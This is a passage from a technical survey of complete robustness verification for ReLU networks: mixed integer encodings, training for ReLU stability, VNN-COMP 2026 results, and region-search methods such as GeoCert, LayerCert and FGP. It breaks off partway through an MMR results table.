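When the relaxation fails, a complete verifier has to distinguish cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent the two cases of an unstable ReLU by a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For a pre-activation $t$ with bounds $\ell<0<u$ and an output $z$, the constraints are

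$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge t,\qquad z\le u\,a,\qquad z\le t-\ell(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $a=0$, the first and third constraints force $z=0$, and the second then requires $t\le0$. With $a=1$, the second and fourth force $z=t$, and the first requires $t\ge0$. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle. The third requires $a\ge z/u$. The fourth is loosest when $a$ is smallest, so we substitute $a=z/u$ and get $z\le u(t-\ell)/(u-\ell)$, which is the triangle's upper side. So the relaxation from the previous section is this exact encoding without the requirement that $a$ be an integer.

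A stable unit needs no binary variable, because a single equation, $z=t$ or $z=0$, describes it over the whole ball. If $k$ units are unstable over the ball, the mixed integer program has $k$ binary variables for the ReLUs, however large the network is.

The full program also contains the linear layers, the limits on the input and the condition that some other class scores higher than the original class. If the program has no solution, the input is robust within those limits. Minimizing the distance from $x$ also gives the exact robustness radius. The objective is linear for $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ and quadratic for $l_2$.

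Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let every $a$ vary between 0 and 1. If the relaxed program has no solution, neither does the exact one, and the proof is complete. Otherwise, they pick one $a$, set it to 0 in one copy of the program and to 1 in another, and continue with both. Setting $a$ to 0 forces $t\le0$ and setting it to 1 forces $t\ge0$, so each split is a cut along the unit's switching hyperplane, like the cuts of Anderson and colleagues.

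Exact verification depends on good bounds $\ell$ and $u$, since loose ones can make a stable unit look unstable. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose. They then solve linear programs only for units whose sign is still undecided, because a tighter bound on a stable unit would not change its encoding. Restricting the bounds to the ball also speeds up the search. On a convolutional MNIST network, computing them over all valid images instead raised the mean solving time from 0.08 to 56 seconds and the mean number of programs in the search from 2 to 650.

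### Counts under different training methods

Tjeng and colleagues counted the stable units of several MNIST networks over $l_\infty$ balls of radius 0.1. The table gives averages per test image. "Semidefinite" training minimizes a semidefinite programming bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | Network | Units | Stable | Unstable | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong–Kolter | large convolutional | 48,064 | 47,752 | 312 | 46.3 |
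| Wong–Kolter | small convolutional | 4,804 | 4,683 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial | small convolutional | 4,804 | 4,258 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Adversarial | two hidden layers | 400 | 345 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Semidefinite | one hidden layer | 500 | 202 | 298 | 312.4 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable units and takes almost 40 times as long to verify. The total number of units is a poor predictor of verification time, since the slowest network in the table has only 500.

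The number of unstable units doesn't determine the time either, as the first and last rows show. Part of the difference in time comes from the output layer. If a class's highest possible score over the ball is below another class's lowest, the verifier can ignore that class. It could ignore about seven of the ten classes on average for the large convolutional network, but none for the semidefinite one.

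For the small Wong–Kolter network, an attack had given a lower bound of 4.11% on the robust test error, and the linear bound had given an upper bound of 5.82%. Solving the mixed integer program for every test image gave the exact value, 4.38%. Even 121 unstable units would allow more than $10^{36}$ activation patterns, but the solver finished without branching for over 95% of the images.

This stability is closely tied to the training radius. Wong and Kolter had trained the same network for a radius of 0.1. When Tjeng and colleagues varied the ball's radius, the number of units they could not prove stable rose sharply just beyond 0.102. Training had apparently pushed many switching hyperplanes just outside the training ball.

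The largest network they verified has 107,496 units and classifies CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 8/255, about 1,900 units were unstable, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But this network misclassifies 73% of the *unperturbed* images, so making it verifiable greatly reduced its accuracy.

### Training for stability

Stability can also be an explicit training goal. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty for each hidden unit, which they call the RS loss:

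$$-\tanh(1+u\,\ell).$$

The product $u\ell$ is negative when the unit is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign. Minimizing the penalty raises this product. The penalty is smooth, so it provides gradients, unlike a plain count of unstable units. It also levels off for very unstable units, so it has little effect on them. At $\ell=-2$ and $u=2$, its slope with respect to the product is about 1% of the maximum.

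For training, Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds by interval arithmetic. These bounds are too wide, so the penalty covers some stable units as well as every unstable one. To tighten the bounds, they cancel terms that pass through units known to be on. For example, if an input $v\in[0,1]$ feeds two units with pre-activations $v+2$ and $2-v$, plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5 for the sum of their outputs. Both units are always on, so the $v$ terms cancel and the sum is exactly 4.

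The next table shows how verification of the small convolutional MNIST architecture improved with each added measure, again at radius 0.1. "Weight pruning" sets very small weights to zero. "ReLU pruning" replaces a unit with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of training images, and with the identity if it is off for fewer than 10%.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Unstable units | Proven robust | Mean solving time |
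|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + $l_1$ penalty on weights | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + RS loss | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

(The first row covers only 100 images with a limit of one hour each. The others cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds.)

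The RS loss made solving 13 times faster here, 4 to 13 times faster across the three MNIST radii tested, and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison on MNIST, a heavier penalty reduced the number of unstable units to 16% of the number without a penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but test accuracy fell by 1.00 percentage point. Weight pruning nearly halved the solving time without changing the number of unstable units much, so sparse weights speed up solving even when they don't make more units stable.

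A network can have higher proven accuracy without being more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the RS loss raised the share of images proven robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, while clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to faster verification, which let the solver finish more proofs within the time limit.

The MMR penalty of Croce and colleagues pushes region edges away from the training points, which also stabilizes neurons. They point out that many strong verification methods work well only if most activations stay constant under small changes to the input. In their timing experiment on 1,000 MNIST points, exact verification of a plain network took about 2,000 minutes and certified about 1% of the points. For the networks with wide regions, it took 35 to 79 minutes and certified 99.3% to 100%.

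Pushing most hyperplanes out of the ball makes a network easier for a complete verifier to check, even if no region contains the whole ball. A single hyperplane that stays close is still enough to spoil the region certificate.

### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the switching hyperplanes of selected units instead of moving them. It replaces their ReLUs with linear functions $\alpha t+\beta$, with a trainable slope and intercept for each unit. A grafted unit has no on and off states, so its hyperplane no longer separates linear regions, and verification needs neither a triangle relaxation nor a binary variable for it.

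The method starts from an adversarially trained network and ranks the units in two ways. The instability score $r_u$ ranks them by the number of images for which they are unstable. The significance score $r_s$ ranks them by how much they matter to the network, for example by the size of the gradient at their activation. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The method grafts the units with the highest value of

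$$\gamma\,r_u-r_s,$$

so it prefers units that are often unstable but contribute little. It selects them in batches and lowers $\gamma$ from 2 to 0 along the way. The early batches thus favour unstable units, and the last one depends only on significance. Further training then adjusts the slopes and intercepts to recover accuracy.

Ordinary pruning is the special case $\alpha=\beta=0$. The ReLU pruning of Xiao and colleagues allows only the zero function and the identity, so the trainable version gives the network more freedom. The resulting certificates apply only to the grafted network, not to the original.

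With this method, Chen and colleagues applied complete verification to networks with at least 17 million parameters and certified 32.30% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, without certified training. Before grafting, some of their networks had so many unstable neurons that the verifier could not load them into 48 GB of GPU memory. Avoiding certified training also saves time, since the certified methods they cite needed 2,000 to 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 100 to 200 for adversarial training.

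### What complete verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on equal-cost hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. That competition had 30 benchmarks, up from 25 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

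The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Like the Wong–Kolter method, it passes linear bounds backwards through the network, but it optimizes the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent. If the bound is too weak, it splits unstable ReLUs into their on and off cases and uses these constraints to compute the next bound. GPUs make this fast, and for smaller networks the tool can also use a mixed integer program.

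Second place, with 3,108 problems solved, went to Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months, largely with an AI coding assistant.

The entry called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. It runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's total, but proved only 544 properties. (It took part in fewer benchmarks than the winner, so the difference is not due to branching alone.)

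The proposers of each benchmark choose its problems and time limits, so the 94% figure does not describe typical networks. Network size can be misleading too. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel, which may leave few units unstable.

A more relevant test uses networks that have already undergone certified training. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks and the results of α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks.

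| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, even the best complete verifier, given about 17 minutes per image, times out on too many images to establish whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but if every timed-out image were robust, the wide network would lead by 74.61% to 72.62%.

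Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes problems harder without changing what the network computes. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which stable neurons have become unstable. A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose that $t$ stays between 1 and 3 over a ball. The stable unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ then has the same output as

$$2+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-t),$$

which uses two unstable units. The robustness radius depends only on the function, whereas stability, $d_B$ and verification time also depend on how the weights represent it.

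Bugs in a verification tool can make its proofs wrong. The competition recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. To catch such errors, one benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, and another contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The organizers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that others can check.

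## Searching outward through many regions

A mixed integer program covers the whole ball at once and branches on the units that might switch on or off. A more geometric method can also extend the region certificate to a complete verifier. The search starts in the region containing $x$, crosses that region's nearest face, and continues outward until it reaches the decision boundary.

### Checking a few neighbours

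Croce and colleagues search outward through up to five neighbouring regions. They keep a lower bound $l$, the distance to the nearest hyperplane of the region, and an upper bound $u$, the distance to the decision boundary inside the region (infinite if there is none). If $l<u$, they cross the nearest hyperplane by flipping one entry of the activation pattern and recomputing all the hyperplanes for the new pattern. If the new region contains a closer piece of the decision boundary, $u$ falls. The new hyperplanes join the sorted list, and $l$ rises to the distance of the next one. If $u$ is now smaller than $l$, $u$ is the exact radius.

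In the small network with score $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$, the point $C=(0.2,-0.1)$ has a region certificate of 0.1 and a true $l_2$ radius of 0.632. The search first enters the upper right quadrant, where the unit for $x_2$ is active. This step raises the lower bound to 0.2 and reduces the upper bound from infinity to 0.632.

On Fashion-MNIST, the check raises the average bound from 0.30 to 0.41 for the MMR-trained network with one hidden layer, and from 0.56 to 0.64 for the one with ten. The 0.64 bound is close to the 0.68 proved with the Wong–Kolter relaxation. On MNIST with ten layers, the bound rises only from 0.31 to 0.33. These networks have 1,024 hidden units, so five regions may be a small fraction of those surrounding an image.

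Croce and colleagues call their description a sketch because it leaves out several case distinctions. One of them already comes up at C, where the line $x_1=0$ borders both of the quadrants explored so far. Two unexplored quadrants therefore lie behind the line, at different distances from C.

### Why the regions fit together

GeoCert, an algorithm by Jordan and colleagues, removes the limit of five. It looks for the largest ball around $x$ that fits into the union of all the polytopes on which the network predicts the same class as at $x$. The radius of this ball is the distance from $x$ to the boundary of the union.

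For arbitrary polytopes, that boundary can be very complicated. For example, 100 thin, straight walls can cut through a flat plate in three dimensions at right angles to it. Two inequalities are enough to define each of these 101 shapes, but the walls can divide the top of the plate into $1+100+4{,}950=5{,}051$ pieces, each a separate part of the union's boundary. Jordan and colleagues prove that with $k$ such shapes in $n$ dimensions, the number of pieces can grow as $k^{n-1}$.

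The difficulty arises when polytopes pass through one another. A *polyhedral complex* avoids this because it is a collection of polytopes in which any two that meet intersect in a face of both (a whole side, an edge or a corner). Each side of a polytope then either coincides with a side of another or lies entirely on the boundary of the union. So if $M$ inequalities define all the polytopes together, the boundary has at most $M$ pieces, and finding the nearest one takes at most $M$ convex programs.

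The linear regions of a ReLU network form such a complex. A first-layer hyperplane cuts a polytope into two parts that share a side. A deeper unit cuts each existing region along a different hyperplane, but its pre-activation is continuous, so the cuts in two neighbouring regions meet at the same points on their common side. The difference between the predicted class's score and a rival's is also continuous and piecewise affine, so removing the parts where a rival scores higher still leaves a complex. Restricting the inputs to the box of valid images also leaves a complex.

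For generic weights, exactly one ReLU switches at each facet between two regions, so the search can find the region on the other side by flipping one entry of the pattern, as Croce and colleagues do.

### A queue of facets

The number $M$ counts the inequalities of *all* regions, which are far too many to list. GeoCert opens regions only as it needs them:

1. Compute the distance from $x$ to every facet of its region, and put the facets in a queue ordered by distance.
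2. Remove ("pop") the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the robustness radius.
4. Otherwise, open the region behind it (unless the search has already done so), add that region's facets to the queue, and return to step 2.

At C, the search runs as follows:

| Facet popped | Proven bound | Region opened | Distances added |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | – | lower right | 0.1 and 0.2 |
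| $x_2=0$, right half | 0.1 | upper right | 0.224 and 0.632 (decision) |
| $x_1=0$, lower half | 0.2 | lower left | 0.224 |
| $x_1=0$, upper half | 0.224 | upper left | 0.632 (decision) |
| decision facet | 0.632 | – | – |

The second facet at 0.224 leads to a quadrant that is already open, so popping it changes nothing.

The first decision facet the search pops is the nearest one. To see why, suppose this facet is at distance $d$, but some point $y$ on the decision boundary is closer to $x$. The straight line from $x$ to $y$ starts in the opened regions. Either $y$ lies on a facet of one of them, or the line leaves them through a facet before it reaches $y$. In both cases the queue holds a facet closer than $d$, which the search would have popped first. By the same argument, the distance of each popped facet is a valid certificate at that moment, so a user can interrupt GeoCert at any time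 and keep the last bound.

The distances in the queue are harder to compute than $d_B$, because distances to hyperplanes are not enough for regions that do not contain $x$. For example, the line $x_1=0$ is 0.2 away from C, but its upper half is 0.224 away. GeoCert therefore solves a convex program for each facet.

A region can have as many facets as the network has hidden units, so Jordan and colleagues try to avoid solving most of these programs. Any known adversarial example gives an upper bound $U$ on the radius. A facet can be skipped if its hyperplane does not intersect the part of the image box within $U$ of $x$, which a quick interval calculation detects. Units that are stable over that part of the box produce no facets there either.

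### Skipping regions where the lead is large

With distance as the ordering, GeoCert must open every region that meets the ball of the true radius, even where the network's prediction is in no danger. Jordan and colleagues therefore offer a second ordering, which uses Lipschitz constants $L_s$ for the leads $f_c-f_s$. It ranks a point $y$ by

$$\phi(y)=\|y-x\|_p+\min_{s\neq c}\frac{f_c(y)-f_s(y)}{L_s},$$

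and a facet by the smallest value of $\phi$ on it. The second term is a lower bound on the distance that remains from $y$ to the decision boundary. On the decision boundary this term is zero, so $\phi$ equals the distance there. Moving away from $x$ by a length $t$ raises the first term by $t$ and lowers the second by at most $t$. So $\phi$ never falls along a ray from $x$, which is all that the proof of correctness needs.

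At C, with $L=\sqrt5$, the search starts from the Lipschitz certificate of 0.537 instead of zero. It pops the facet towards the upper right quadrant and then the one towards the upper left, both with the value 0.626. It then pops the decision facet at 0.632 and stops. It never opens the lower left quadrant, whose facet has the value 0.647, because the score there is too high for the decision boundary to be close.

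The drawback is that the minimum over rivals makes $\phi$ non-convex, so each facet may need a separate program for every rival class.

### How GeoCert performs

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on small networks that separate the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 128 images for each. The table gives the average radius and the average time in seconds.

| Hidden units | Norm | Exact radius | GeoCert | Mixed integer program |
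|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $l_\infty$ | 0.191 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 70 | $l_2$ | 1.555 | 4.79 | 4.03 |
| 40 | $l_\infty$ | 0.187 | 4.03 | 0.69 |
| 40 | $l_2$ | 1.607 | 21.85 | 5.83 |

The mixed integer program is faster every time. GeoCert also takes three to five times longer on the network with *fewer* units.

GeoCert should have an advantage when time runs out, because a partial search still yields a bound. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither GeoCert nor the mixed integer program finished within 300 seconds per image. GeoCert had the larger lower bound on every image tested, for example 2.251 against 2.0. Part of this lead arose because the mixed integer program tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have returned a bound between 2 and 4. On another image, GeoCert started with a bound of 1.319 from a fast Lipschitz method, and five minutes of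 search raised it only to 1.356.

The exact distances also show how much attacks can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial image. The nearest adversarial images that GeoCert found were on average 31.6% closer in $l_2$ than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Searching layer by layer

Each layer of the network divides the cells formed by the layers before it. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, an algorithm that, unlike GeoCert, uses this hierarchy.

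LayerCert's queue holds partial patterns, which record only the units of the first few layers. When LayerCert pops a cell of layer $l$, it finds the smaller cell of layer $l+1$ that contains the popped cell's nearest point to $x$, and adds that smaller cell to the queue at the same distance. It also computes the distances to the popped cell's siblings, which have the same parent cell and differ in one unit of layer $l$. It looks for a decision boundary inside a cell only when it pops a full pattern.

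LayerCert reaches the full regions in the same order as GeoCert but solves fewer programs. It computes one distance per pattern, whereas GeoCert may approach the same region through several facets, as it did with the upper left quadrant at C. LayerCert also skips neighbours that differ in an earlier layer, because the search handles those higher in the hierarchy. Its programs are smaller too. In a network with three layers of 20 units, a program for a first-layer cell needs the constraints of 20 units instead of 60. Lim and colleagues prove that each program LayerCert solves can be matched to its own GeoCert program, which has at least the same constraints, provided that the nearest adversarial input is not at exactly the same distance as some region.

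The hierarchy also lets a quick incomplete check remove many regions at once. If interval arithmetic shows that the class cannot change in the part of a cell inside the ball, LayerCert drops the cell and everything in it. A linear lower bound on the lead, as in the polyhedral envelope, narrows the search further by confining the decision boundary to a half-space. LayerCert starts its search at the nearest point of the half-space and ignores facets that do not intersect the half-space.

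The comparison again uses the digits 1 and 7, with 100 images per network. Each run computes the exact $l_\infty$ radius or stops once it has proven a radius of at least 0.3. The table entries give the average number of convex programs and the average time.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert | GeoCert, Lipschitz ordering | LayerCert, basic | LayerCert, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 3,298 (212 s) | 1,055 (90 s) | 1,618 (63 s) | 613 (23 s) |
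| 4 × 30 | 18 (1.5 s) | 16 (1.6 s) | 12 (0.7 s) | 11 (0.6 s) |
| 2 × 50 | 1,740 (253 s) | 507 (118 s) | 1,620 (112 s) | 378 (24 s) |
| 3 × 50 | 1,567 (410 s) | 924 (317 s) | 3,132 (240 s) | 1,844 (128 s) |

On the first network, the basic version halves the number of programs and spends about 40% less time on each. With both aids, LayerCert is nine times faster than plain GeoCert and four times faster than GeoCert with the Lipschitz ordering.

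LayerCert's higher program count in the last row does not contradict the theorem. Every method reached the 1,800-second limit on at least one image of that network, and a faster method solves more programs within the limit. The times are not comparable with those of Jordan and colleagues, because Lim and colleagues replaced the commercial solver with open-source ones and used a single processor core. Lim and colleagues leave a detailed comparison with branch-and-bound verifiers to future work, so these results establish only that LayerCert improves on GeoCert.

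### Projecting onto hyperplanes instead of facets

LayerCert still solves hundreds of convex programs per image on some of these networks. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm, FGP, that solves no convex programs and instead uses the dual-norm formula to compute the distance to the whole hyperplane containing a facet.

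FGP takes a fixed radius $\epsilon$ and visits regions from a queue, starting with the region of $x$. In each region it first checks the decision hyperplanes. If one is closer than $\epsilon$, FGP runs the point on that hyperplane nearest to $x$ through the network. If the point's class differs from that of $x$, FGP has found an adversarial example; otherwise it returns "unknown". If no decision hyperplane is that close, FGP flips each unit whose hyperplane is closer than $\epsilon$ and adds the resulting patterns to the queue. When the queue is empty, $x$ is robust at $\epsilon$.

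A hyperplane is never farther away than the facet it contains, so FGP may visit more regions than necessary but never skips a necessary one. Some of the activation patterns it visits may not occur for any input. The extra visits take time but cannot produce a false proof.

Point C illustrates both ways in which the answer can be "unknown":

- For $\epsilon=0.5$, FGP visits all four quadrants, finds no decision hyperplane within reach and correctly reports that C is robust.
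- For $\epsilon=0.61$, the hyperplane $x_2=\frac12$ of the upper left quadrant is within reach, at distance 0.6. Its nearest point to C is $(0.2,\,0.5)$, which lies in the *upper right* quadrant, where the score is still 0.2. FGP returns "unknown", although C is robust at this radius.
- For $\epsilon=0.65$, an adversarial example exists just beyond the bend at $(0,\frac12)$. FGP now also tests the nearest point on the other decision hyperplane, $(-0.08,\,0.46)$, but the score there is 0.08. The answer is again "unknown".

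FGP could settle such cases by solving a convex program, but this would take longer. Fromherz and colleagues instead let the search continue after an inconclusive test, since it may still find an adversarial example elsewhere. This roughly halved the number of unknown results in their tests. A variant with an ordered queue returns a lower bound instead of an answer for a fixed $\epsilon$. At C, it certifies 0.6.

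The comparison of FGP with GeoCert used 100 test images per network, an $l_2$ radius of 0.25 and a limit of 120 seconds. The first three networks had adversarial training, and the last had MMR training. Times are medians.

| Network | FGP time | Unknown | Timed out | GeoCert time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.012 s | 4 | 1 | 11 s | 9 |
| MNIST, 9 × 20 | 7.4 s | 3 | 37 | over 120 s | 80 |
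| MNIST, 3 × 40 | 6.7 s | 3 | 37 | over 120 s | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 × 100 | 0.057 s | 7 | 0 | over 120 s | 50 |

On the smallest network, FGP is about 900 times faster than GeoCert and leaves fewer images undecided, even counting unknown results. Some of the speed comes from using a GPU, which can compute the projections for many regions in parallel.

The mixed integer program took a median of 97 seconds on the smallest network and timed out on every image for the others. This reverses its ranking against GeoCert in the tests of Jordan and colleagues. In those tests, the methods had to find the exact radius on networks with two classes and sparse weights, whereas here they had to check a small fixed radius on networks with ten classes.

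FGP can also handle a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained with the RS loss of Xiao and colleagues. At radius 0.1 it decided all 100 images, with a median time of 0.058 seconds, and proved 86 of them robust. But certified accuracy was only 27%, so the network misclassified most of those 86.

FGP is best suited to $l_2$. In $l_\infty$, a hyperplane can have many nearest points, and FGP tests an arbitrary one. At an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01 on the smallest MNIST network, GeoCert found adversarial examples for five images, while FGP found none and returned "unknown" for six.

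FGP rarely finishes on larger networks, but its lower bounds can still be useful. After 60 seconds on a Fashion-MNIST network with three layers of 1,000 units, its average bound was 0.083. The Fast-Lin method of Weng and colleagues gave an average bound of 0.021 in less than two seconds.

### The number of regions in the ball

All of these searches take time roughly proportional to the number of regions they open. LayerCert and FGP mainly reduce the work per region. Doubling the width of the three-layer MNIST network from 20 to 40 units multiplied FGP's median time by more than 500. The Fashion-MNIST network has almost 17 times as many units as the wider MNIST network, but FGP finished on every image because MMR training had pushed most region edges away from the data. LayerCert likewise needed 11 programs on a network with 120 units but 613 on one with 60.

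A linear relaxation can verify many regions with a single linear program, so this limit does not apply to it in the same way. A region-by-region search must visit each one, unless it uses bounds from such relaxations to skip some, as LayerCert does.

Recent work on enumerating regions comes from control theory, where the input is the state of a physical system and has only a few dimensions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) checks networks meant to prove a system safe. Such a network $h$ must be non-negative at all starting states and negative at all unsafe ones, and no trajectory may leave the set where $h\ge0$. The algorithm only needs to check these conditions along the surface $h=0$ and at one sample point each in the starting set and the unsafe set. It finds a first region on the surface by bisecting a line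 between a point with $h>0$ and one with $h<0$, then moves from region to region through the facets that the surface crosses.

This avoids searching regions away from the surface, but it finds all the relevant regions only if the surface is connected. A robustness certificate could not rely on that assumption, because a disconnected piece of the decision boundary might be closest to the input.

The running times, which include the safety checks in each region, rise steeply with dimension. A network with two layers of 96 units took 774 seconds in two dimensions and 19,686 seconds in three. In six dimensions, a network with two layers of just 12 units took 31,113 seconds, or more than eight hours.

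*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) enumerates regions in parallel to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium. It uses the same hierarchy as LayerCert, for a different purpose. The cells inside one parent cell never overlap with those inside another, so separate processors can explore different parent cells without sharing a list of visited cells. Within each parent cell, the algorithm crosses facets one at a time and uses a small linear program to check that a new cell is not empty or flat. Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve enumerates regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools.

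That speed does not carry over to images. Hyperlyve finds the facets of a cell with a geometric algorithm whose running time can grow as $m^{\lfloor p/2\rfloor}$ for $m$ hyperplanes in $p$ dimensions. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice as $p$ grows, but the number of regions grows as well. One layer of 100 units in general position creates about 167,000 regions in three dimensions, 4.1 million in four and 79 million in five. When the task is to list every region, two extra dimensions therefore outweigh a 150-fold speedup.

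## Training networks to have wide regions around the data

Ordinary training leaves region edges very close to most images, so checking a single region certifies almost nothing and a search has to examine many. Croce and colleagues designed the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR) penalty to prevent this.

### The two terms of the penalty

The smaller of $d_B$ and $d_D$ is a lower bound on the robustness radius, so MMR penalizes each of them when it is short:

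$$\mathrm{MMR}(x)=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Each term is a hinge function that decreases linearly until the distance reaches its target, $\gamma_B$ or $\gamma_D$, and is zero beyond that. Its gradient with respect to distance is therefore constant for hyperplanes within the target distance and zero for those farther away.

The bar marks a signed version of the local decision distance, which uses the true label $y$ instead of the predicted class:

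$$\bar d_D(x)=\min_{s\neq y}\ \frac{f_y(x)-f_s(x)}{\|V^{(L+1)}_y-V^{(L+1)}_s\|_q}.$$

The signed distance to the decision hyperplane is negative at a misclassified point, so the second term is always above 1 there and grows with the size of the error. If the distance were unsigned, training would push the point deeper into the wrong class, because that also increases the distance. The region distance needs no sign, since neither side of a region edge is wrong.

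For example, take the small network with score $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$ and the point $B=(0.5,0.2)$, where $d_B=0.2$ and $d_D\approx0.492$. If both targets are 0.6 and the prediction is correct, the penalty is

$$\Big(1-\frac{0.2}{0.6}\Big)+\Big(1-\frac{0.492}{0.6}\Big)\approx0.667+0.180=0.847.$$

If the prediction is wrong, $\bar d_D$ is $-0.492$ and the penalty rises to 2.487.

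Most of the 0.847 comes from the edge $x_2=0$, although crossing that edge does not endanger the prediction at B. MMR raises the certificate even at points whose true radius is already large enough.

Setting $\gamma_D$ below $\gamma_B$ puts more weight on wide regions and gives more points with $d_D\le d_B$, where the certificate is exact. In a grid search, however, Croce and colleagues found that equal values worked best, usually at 1.5 to 2 times the radius at which they measured robustness.

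### Averaging over the nearest hyperplanes

As written, the penalty moves only one region hyperplane and one decision hyperplane per training point in each update. The next hyperplane may be just behind. In practice, Croce and colleagues average over the $k_B$ nearest region hyperplanes and the $k_D$ nearest decision hyperplanes:

$$k\mathrm{MMR}(x)=\frac1{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B^i(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\frac1{k_D}\sum_{i=1}^{k_D}\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\bar d_D^i(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big),$$

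where $d_B^i$ and $\bar d_D^i$ are the $i$-th smallest distances. At B, the second region hyperplane is 0.5 away. With $k_B=2$, the region term becomes the average of 0.667 and 0.167, which is 0.417, and the whole penalty is 0.597.

Moving many hyperplanes at once speeds up training. It also makes more units stable, which helps other verification methods. Certificates that extend over several regions depend on more than the nearest edge, so moving many hyperplanes matters for them too.

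The full training objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,k\mathrm{MMR}(x_i)\Big],$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Two schedules make training more stable. Over the 100 passes through the data, $k_B$ falls linearly from 10% to 2% of the hidden units, or from about 102 to 20 in a network with 1,024 units. The penalty first moves a large group of hyperplanes and then concentrates on those closest to each point. The penalty weight starts at $\lambda/10$ and rises linearly to $\lambda$ over the first ten passes, so the network can begin to learn the classes before the penalty reaches full strength. (The main text describes $k_D$ as decreasing too, but the appendix fixes it at the number of classes, which covers every rival.)

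In the experiment on verification time, increasing the weight $\lambda$ made networks faster to verify only up to $\lambda=2$. At $\lambda=3$, the network was less robust and verification slowed down again.

### Test error and proven error

Croce and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with MMR alone and with MMR plus adversarial training, in which half of each batch consists of attacked images. The table compares these networks in $l_\infty$ with networks trained by adversarial training alone and by Wong–Kolter training. All figures are errors in percent. The lower bound on the robust error comes mainly from attacks. An image counts as an error in the upper bound unless the Wong–Kolter bound or a mixed integer program with a 120-second limit proves it robust. Both bounds cover the first 1,000 test images.

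| Data set, radius | Training | Test error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.82 | 3.0 | 100 |
| | Wong–Kolter | 1.26 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| | MMR | 1.65 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| | MMR + adversarial | 1.19 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 11.54 | 21.5 | 73.0 |
| | Wong–Kolter | 21.73 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
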